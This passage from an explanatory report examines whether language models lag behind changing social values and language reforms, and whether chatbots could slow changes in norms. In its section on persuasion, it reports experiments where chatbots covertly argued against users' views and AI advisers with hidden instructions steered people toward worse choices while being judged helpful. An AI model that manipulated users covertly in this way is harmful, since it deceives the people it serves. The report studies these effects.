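When a prompt named only the country, the models placed it fairly close to its position in the latest survey. The average error ranged from 0.15 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 0.24 for Qwen3.6-Plus, on a scale where the average country is 0.40 from the center of the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 away. Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Most of these countries' languages have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training text probably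 isn't the whole explanation.

### Estimating the lag

Daryani and colleagues measured how many years a model's description of a country lagged behind the latest survey. They took the model's answers to the prompts that didn't specify a year and found the survey wave closest to them on the map. If the closest wave is from 2006 and the latest is from 2018, the lag is 12 years. They left out four countries whose values had barely changed.

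| Model | Average lag in years (95% interval) | Median lag in years | Countries closest to their latest survey, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) | 6.0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) | 5.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) | 0 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) | 0 | 20 |

These figures are coarse because the surveys are years apart. Canada's are from 2000, 2006 and 2020. If its values changed steadily, a model that described the Canada of 2012 would be closest to the 2006 survey and be assigned a lag of 14 years, while one that described the Canada of 2014 would be closest to the 2020 survey and be assigned a lag of zero.

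The method also can't produce a negative lag, since no survey is later than the latest one, so any random error in a model's placement can only add to the lag. These errors are often larger than the changes the researchers were trying to date. Claude placed South Korea 0.44 away from its position in the latest survey, but the country's surveyed position moved only 0.16 in total over the two steps around its sharpest turn. With an error that large, which survey is closest depends partly on chance.

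Picking a survey at random for each country would give an average lag of about eight years and match the latest survey in about 11 of the 36 countries. Claude's results are barely better than that. The average distance to each survey is more informative. On average, all four models were closest to the latest surveys and furthest from the oldest, so they reflect recent values more than old ones. Claude was almost as close to the second-latest survey (0.184) as to the latest (0.180), which suggests that it describes countries roughly as they were midway between the two, about four years before the latest survey. The gap was wider for Gemini (0.186 and 0.155), so its lag is probably shorter.

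These lags are measured from the latest survey, which may itself be old. The latest American survey in the data is from 2017, so a model that matched it exactly would show no lag, even in 2026.

### How much of the change models capture

Daryani and colleagues then named the year of each survey in the prompt and checked whether the models' answers changed as people's answers had. In ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, values had moved in a clear direction. Claude captured a median of 45% of that movement, Gemini 56%, GPT-5.5 58% and Qwen 68%. In the four countries where values had changed little, every model showed slightly more movement than the surveys did.

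Most of the 40 countries drifted toward secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right just by moving every country that way. To test for this, the researchers compared each step in a model's path with the country's actual change in a different period. If the model reflected when each country changed, the match should have worsened. Only Gemini's match worsened consistently. Switching periods made no difference for Qwen, even though Qwen had captured the most movement.

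A model relying on a general story of modernization would also miss reversals, which the surveys clearly show in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Four models were tested on these six countries, and they reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. A case counted only if the model's estimates turned sharply at the right survey and moved at least half as far as the survey results. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe reversed at the right time but moved only 19% as far.

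Naming the year of the latest survey didn't improve the models' placement of countries. The average error changed by less than 0.01 for every model. This is a weak test, since a question without a year already implies the present, but it suggests that users can't remove a lag in values by adding the date to their prompt. Stating a year also did little to change the verb tenses models used.

A model can underestimate how much values have changed and still describe the present correctly. If it is right about Germans today but captures only half of the change since 2006, its error is that it makes the Germans of 2006 look too modern. A model could slow change only by describing the present as though it were the past, and errors of that kind were smaller.

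### Lagging and leaning conservative

Most of the countries had moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model that was only behind the times should place those countries too close to the traditional and survival ends.

On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 each placed countries slightly too far toward traditional values, by about 0.05, while Qwen placed them 0.07 too far toward secular ones. But on the self-expression axis, Qwen placed countries too far toward self-expression by 0.12, GPT-5.5 by 0.09 and Claude by 0.04, while Gemini showed no lean. So GPT-5.5 described people as holding more self-expressive values than they had reported in the latest surveys, even though its average lag was six years.

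A model that lags behind a society's values can look conservative or liberal, depending on which way the society has moved. Several former Soviet republics shifted toward traditional and survival values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. A model that still described them as they were before the collapse would have made them look more liberal than they were. Comparing a model's answers with surveys from different years can also mistake a constant bias for a lag. If a country has moved toward survival values, a model that exaggerates self-expression everywhere will place it closer to an older survey.

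The models' lean toward self-expression may reflect the people whose text and ratings they learned from. Daryani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' answers resembled the opinions of Americans and Protestant Europeans. When they asked models about "a population of adults" without naming a country, the answers were closest to the models' descriptions of countries such as Uruguay, Argentina, the United States and Taiwan.

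### Describing values and applying them

All of these results concern how models describe other people's values. A model can correctly estimate that most adults in a country disapprove of homosexuality and still encourage a gay teenager there who asks for advice. It can also have an outdated estimate of a country's views on divorce and still give advice that most people there would now accept. Developers heavily shape the advice a model gives during post-training, so the lags above don't directly apply to that advice.

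The values a model applies may also vary with the language and topic of the question. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined which position each of 11 models treats as politically neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. Between the two languages that differed most, the neutral position on public transport shifted in the same direction in all 11 models. On other topics, the gap between those languages was smaller or reversed. A model that applies different values to the same topic in different languages probably doesn't lag behind changing values by a single amount.

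A direct test would ask a model for advice on everyday dilemmas where polls have recorded changing opinions, such as whether an unmarried couple should live together. Researchers could ask in each country's main language and check which year's majority opinion the advice matched. They can already do something similar with language reforms, which are deliberate efforts to change usage for social reasons. For example, a model that changes "chairman" to "chairperson" in someone's text is applying a norm, and researchers know roughly when people adopted it.

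### Gender-neutral job titles

*Gender-Related Language Trends in Online Written News* (James, 2022) found that titles ending in "-man" dominated online news in the early 2010s, but that many neutral titles had overtaken them by 2021. The *AP Stylebook*, which many American news organizations follow, advised against "-person" titles until 2016, called them acceptable from 2017 and began to recommend neutral forms only in 2022, according to BYU's *Language that Lifts*.

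Models go along with this reform when they edit. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions*, asked GPT-4o and three smaller models to improve sentences from personal web pages. They made three versions of each of 527 sentences, with a masculine, a feminine and a neutral title, such as "fireman", "firewoman" and "firefighter". The models replaced gendered titles more often than neutral ones, mostly with neutral wording, and often explained that this was more inclusive. (They sometimes removed a neutral title too. One changed "outdoorsperson" to sound more "natural".)

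The models did not replace gendered job titles consistently. A model might keep "fireman" when the user mentioned a friend's pronouns only in passing, but change it to "firefighter" when the user stated the same pronouns outright. Stating the friend's gender made the odds of replacing the title about 17 times as high for GPT-4o and about three times as high for the other models.

If users accept these edits, models are speeding up the reform. It is less clear whether the models are ahead of common usage, because the study didn't compare them with human editors, who might have made many of the same changes. Neutral titles were also already common in the models' training text.

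### Singular "they"

People have long used "they" for someone unknown, as in "someone left their umbrella". Using it for a particular, named person, often because that person is nonbinary, is newer. Merriam-Webster chose "they" as its 2019 word of the year, a choice that the American Historical Association (2020) links to a rise in use.

Models readily use singular "they" in its older sense, for a person whose gender is unstated. In an example from *ProText* (2026), Gemini rewrote a message from a shopper of unstated gender to say that "the customer" was buying a gift for "their husband".

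Language models have more trouble with the newer use of singular "they", for a specific named person, than with the older use. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how likely older models were to choose "they" over "he" or "she". In its fitted estimates, Llama 3.1, the newest model tested, has about a 4% chance of choosing "they" in a plain sentence about a named person, and about an 80% chance after a note that the person uses they/them pronouns. The models tested chose "they" about as rarely when asked for "correct" or "natural" language as when asked to sound conservative. But most people also call most named people "he" or "she", so this may show only that the models treated common usage as correct.

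Language models have caught up with singular "they" more in understanding it than in using it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether models could tell from context whether "they" meant one person or several. The best model was less accurate when "they" meant one particular person, but still not significantly worse than people.

In one test, models clearly trailed people in spontaneously using "they" for a single character. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete 23,800 short stories about talking animals whose gender was unstated. Only two stories used "they" this way. According to the University of Washington (2026), about 3% of people who completed a similar story did so, a rate that would have produced about 700 such stories. Those people read an online magazine and may use "they" more than the general public does, but even a tenth of their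 rate would have produced about 70.

This gap probably isn't a lag, because the models also underused "she", which isn't new. They made only 2.2% of the characters female, compared with 13.4% in the human stories. They mostly wrote "he" or "it", or repeated the animal's name. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid assigning a gender, which would reduce the use of "she" as well as the newer pronoun. Newer models also weren't consistently closer to people. GPT-5.1 made 65% of the characters male, compared with 40% for both GPT-4o and the human writers.

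### Reforms in French and German

French speakers traditionally use masculine nouns for mixed groups, such as *les étudiants* for students of any gender. Reformers promote forms that explicitly include women, as well as a newer pronoun, *iel*, which is similar to singular "they". Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, compared six models' answers to everyday questions with two sets of answers written by people. In all eight sets, explicitly inclusive forms appeared less than once for every hundred nouns referring to people. The models used masculine nouns for mixed or unspecified groups slightly less often than the people did, at 54% to 59% of such nouns compared with 61% to 65%. On this reform, the models roughly follow common usage, which has hardly changed.

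When a question contained such a masculine noun, the share of these nouns in the models' answers rose to between 77% and 80%. The topics of those questions may explain part of this increase, but it suggests that people who use the traditional forms will mostly see them repeated.

Developers can change which forms a model uses without retraining it. Doyen and Todirascu cite German research in which an instruction to write neutrally made neutral forms much more common. A company could update a model's usage soon after a reform, much as the Spanish Academy did with spelling, but someone has to decide which form the model should use. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), the German instructions favor neutral words such as *Team*. They allow the newer asterisk form, as in *Kolleg\*innen* ("colleagues"), only if the user has already written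 an asterisk. A model that follows this rule will use the asterisk with people who already use it but won't introduce it to anyone else.

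## Whether models could hold back changes in social norms

Social norms are shared expectations about how people ought to behave. A chatbot that describes a country's values as they were several years ago would slow a change in those norms only if people adopted its outdated view or heard less of the newer one. Before ChatGPT existed, critics warned that language models could slow such changes.

### The value lock-in argument

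*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) warns of "value-lock", the risk that software built on a language model will keep applying "older, less-inclusive understandings". Activists in social movements choose their words to challenge accepted views, and they create new norms and terms in the process. A model trained on older text doesn't reflect these.

People used to call any doctor "he" by default and now also say "she" or "they", and gay people have reclaimed the former slur "queer". Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model that reproduces earlier usage could make changes like these harder. In their account, a model picks up the norms of a particular community at a particular time. Its users adopt some of its wording and categories, then write text that later models learn from, so the old norms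 keep returning.

Models do learn older norms, but their training text covers decades, so those norms don't all come from a single moment. The comparison with the World Values Survey suggested a lag of several years, though the estimate was rough.

Social movements can also change what models learn about the past. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they also wrote and updated articles about earlier cases. A later model would therefore learn about those cases partly as the movement describes them. This happens only for movements that people write about. Bender and Gebru point out that news media tend to ignore peaceful protests and cover violent ones, so even a model trained on text up to last month could miss a peaceful movement.

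In 2021, Bender and Gebru also doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing norms. That was reasonable at the time, but companies now replace their leading models within months.

Chatbots are widely used, but people don't often ask them about social questions. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. These figures probably understate how often norms come up. A chatbot has to choose a form of address or a job title when someone asks it to polish a wedding invitation or a message about a fireman, even though that person isn't asking about gender.

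The last step, from the model's output to people's norms, had the least evidence. Weidinger and colleagues cite Lazaridou and colleagues' finding that models predict newer text less well, but that finding is about models and doesn't show that anyone's norms changed more slowly.

### Moral advice from machines

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, give a reason to expect slower change even if nobody adopts a machine's views word for word. Their argument covers any machine that makes moral decisions or advises on them. People prefer machines whose judgments match their own, so companies have a commercial reason to build in prevailing values. People then let the machine decide for them, much as some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas. In this account, moral progress comes from minorities who win over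 the majority through argument, example and self-sacrifice, and people who consult a machine hear less from those minorities.

Kenward and Sinclair compare this with English employment law, which still contains rules written for masters and servants, partly because later laws built on them. They worry most about the environment. Many people say they care about it but don't act like it, and a machine whose advice reflects current behavior could reassure them that they're already doing enough.

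The weak point is that chatbots replace conservative voices as well as progressive ones. Suppose one in five people accepts a new norm, and someone asks ten people a year for advice about it. Two will favor the norm. If a chatbot that always gives the majority view replaces half of these conversations, only one answer in ten will favor it. Once four in five people accept the norm, the same chatbot raises the share of favorable answers from 80% to 90%. The chatbot would slow the change until half of people accept the norm, then speed it up.

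Developers could give their machines more progressive values instead. Kenward and Sinclair object that engineers have no democratic mandate to choose those values. They also expect people to reject moral advice from such machines, because people resent anyone who seems morally superior and discount the views of outsiders. They think machines can do little more than offer reasons, which they consider one of the least effective ways to persuade people.

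Later experiments suggest that machines may have more influence. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which some participants thought they were debating a chatbot and others a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. People argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to AI. Many believed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may well react differently to moral advice. If they react the same way, machines could spread both new and prevailing norms more easily than Kenward and Sinclair expected.

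Kenward and Sinclair acknowledged in 2021 that few machines were making moral decisions and that there was little direct evidence. They identified a risk but did not estimate its size.

### When people and a model learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* how a model's constant learning from people could cause lock-in, a state in which a set of beliefs, values or conventions is dominant and very hard to change. Retraining may therefore not solve the problem, even though it would seem to let a model follow people as their norms change.

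In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 people, who don't talk to each other, try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, every person makes a new observation, which contains some random error, and combines all their own observations so far with the language model's latest opinion. The language model combines everyone's opinions into a new one. Each opinion has a weight, which represents confidence. The language model multiplies the weight of each person's opinion by λ₁, and each person multiplies the weight of the language model's opinion by λ₂.

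The trouble is double counting. People treat the language model's opinion as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinions. The language model makes the same mistake in reverse. If everyone holds an opinion with a weight of 1, it comes back to each of them two rounds later with a weight of

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if this number exceeds 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a false value. If it is 1 or less, people's estimates approach the truth.

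With 101 participants (100 people and one language model), lock-in occurs when λ₁λ₂ is above 0.01. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, each only has to be above 0.1. The table follows an opinion that all 100 people hold with a weight of 1.

| λ₁ and λ₂ | Weight in the language model's opinion | Weight when it returns to each person | Weight after five such loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
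| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 1,024 |

Five loops take ten rounds, so by the last row each person has made about ten more observations. These have a combined weight of about 10, against 1,024 for the echo of the first. The newer observations will echo too, but the early ones started sooner and always outweigh them. If the truth then changed, the group's beliefs would hardly change. Similarly, people whose own experience no longer fits a norm might keep following it because a source they trust keeps repeating the old consensus.

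Retraining alone therefore doesn't prevent lock-in. In the equations for competing words, a model that reproduced earlier usage could only delay a change. Here, the language model learns from everyone in every round, and learning more strongly from people (a larger λ₁) makes lock-in more likely. A frozen model couldn't cause this kind of lock-in, because people's own observations would eventually outweigh its unchanging opinion. To prevent lock-in, people or developers would have to discount opinions that have already passed between people and the model, or rely more on independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking as one thing that works against lock-in.

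The result is less alarming than it sounds, partly because "false" here means any value that isn't exactly right. Also, when 100 people make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out, so in the last row of the table the group would typically end up wrong by less than a tenth of one person's usual error. A shared bias at the start would do more harm because it wouldn't cancel out.

The threshold also depends on the language model becoming more confident as more people agree with it. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the language model in the example gave all 100 people together only as much weight as one person (λ₁ = 0.01), lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people trust the language model more than themselves. Nobody has measured either number for a real chatbot.

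Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority they consulted. The authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

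An authority that only averaged opinions would have kept the average near the middle, so the shift may reflect GPT-4.1 Nano's own bias. Lock-in also requires agreement that survives contrary facts. The simulation showed agreement but didn't test whether it would survive, because the simulated people received no new evidence.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

To look for the loop in actual use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They used language models to list the concepts in the conversations and to pick out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then arranged all 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is

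D = 1 − log E[T/T_uv] / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the tree, T_uv is the number on the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts, and E is the average over such pairs. D is 1 if the concepts in people's messages are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

If a feedback loop narrows what people think about, the diversity of value-related concepts in their messages to chatbots should fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also rose with use among light users but fell among heavy users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users discover more uses for a chatbot, and that people who find it unhelpful leave.

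The results were more consistent when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three switches in the data, though one of these results depended on which measure the researchers used. Among the heaviest 1% of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

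A feedback loop, in which the new version learns from people the old one influenced, is only one possible explanation. A new version might attract different users, or be better at certain tasks, so that people bring it a narrower range of questions. A change in post-training might also alter its responses, which would affect what people write next. With only three switches, an unrelated event at about the same time could also matter. Qiu and colleagues controlled for several of these possibilities in their analysis of heavy users, but say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

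The measure also captures the topics people write about, not their opinions on them. If one user argues for abortion and another argues against it, both mention abortion, so they add little diversity. A clear fall in D would be evidence that people's topics had become more similar, but it wouldn't show that their opinions had stopped changing.

### How much chatbots change opinions

All these accounts depend on chatbots being able to influence what people think, which they clearly can in short experiments. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports on experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could substantially raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory,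 depending on their instructions. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theory. This instruction would help less with norms, which usually can't be checked against facts.

Velez and colleagues tested whether this influence carries over to everyday use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

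The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. (On a scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant.)

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue, raising basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. For 40% of participants the subject never came up, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But rarity isn't the whole explanation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations with attempts at persuasion as those with the fewest openings, yet they were no more persuaded. A passing mention in a conversation about something else seems to have little effect.

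A shift of one point every eight weeks would add up to six or seven points a year if none of it faded, which could matter for a slow change in norms. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign of such a buildup. Influence can last at least a few weeks, though. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke positively about it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

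Neither the covert nor the open condition tests whether ordinary chatbots hold back changes in norms over years. The control group also used a chatbot, so any unintended influence that chatbots normally have was present in both groups and canceled out. The covert chatbot also argued against each person's own view, which pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, while an outdated model would push everyone toward the same older norm. The open conversation shows what a chatbot can do in a few minutes when it is trying to persuade someone about manners, which ordinary chatbots aren't trying to do.

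A chatbot may pass on an outdated norm without arguing for it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. A chatbot that changes a job title in someone's email gives no reason, and the person may not notice the change. This is closer to the picture game, in which people copied a chatbot's synonyms without noticing.

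Advice is another likely route. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most people still called them helpful. If a chatbot's advice about friendship or marriage reflected an older norm, people might follow it just as readily. But the experiment measured preferences right after the advice, and its advisers had been instructed to steer people.

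Measuring the effect on norms would take longer and require studying whole groups, because a norm depends partly on what people think others expect. Researchers could randomly assign workplaces to use either a chatbot whose advice and edits follow the norms of ten years ago or one that follows current norms. After a year, they would ask employees what they approve of and what they think their colleagues approve of. The employees would have to agree to this in advance, which might make them more suspicious of the chatbot than people usually are.

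### Other causes of change

Even if chatbots pull people toward older norms, other forces that shape norms are much stronger. A parliament can change what employers are allowed to do, regardless of what chatbots recommend. Social movements use marches, strikes and personal example, and chatbots don't replace any of these. Some norms change mainly because young people grow up with different views from their parents. To slow this, models would have to influence people while they are young, and nobody has yet followed a generation that grew up with chatbots.

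These forces make a standstill unlikely, but they don't rule out a delay. Laws can also preserve old norms, as the rules for masters and servants show. A movement has to persuade people before it can change the law, and a chatbot that repeats the majority view would hinder it most at that stage.

Models can also spread new norms, for example when they change "fireman" to "firefighter". A model that reflects the norms of one country could speed up change in another, where people might find it radical even if people in the first country find it slightly behind the times.

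### What developers' rules cover

Developers increasingly write down how they want their models to handle values. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's post about its rules for model behavior, its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and help them make their own decisions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the rules also forbid steering people by selectively emphasizing or leaving out important perspectives. The first version of the rules, as listed in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, had a blunter default: "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

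Rules like these are well suited to preventing the kind of covert campaign that Velez and colleagues tested. They do less about outdated norms, because a model that treats the consensus of 2020 as neutral can follow a rule against steering and still favor the older view. The rule against leaving out perspectives is more useful, since it should lead a model to mention a newer norm alongside the established one. But this works only if the model has information about the newer norm and the user asks for views rather than a quick edit.

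Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants its general-purpose models to have. Downes (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls ethics "an open intellectual domain that we are mutually discovering" and asks Claude to approach moral questions nondogmatically. That stated aim is close to the opposite of value lock-in. Anthropic also wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values during the current phase of AI development, because training may have given it mistaken values. This should make it easier for the company to correct a model's values.

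Models may not behave this way, because a model that discusses moral questions with an open mind can still have learned most of its examples of good manners from old text.

OpenAI has also promised to revise its rules continuously in response to feedback, in a statement quoted in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes more people will help shape AI. This partly answers Kenward and Sinclair's question about who gave engineers the right to choose, though the company still decides which feedback to accept.

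Developers can also act much faster than the institutions that usually settle such matters, because new instructions to a chatbot affect all its users at once. A company could use them to drop a norm that people have abandoned, or to spread one that few people hold.
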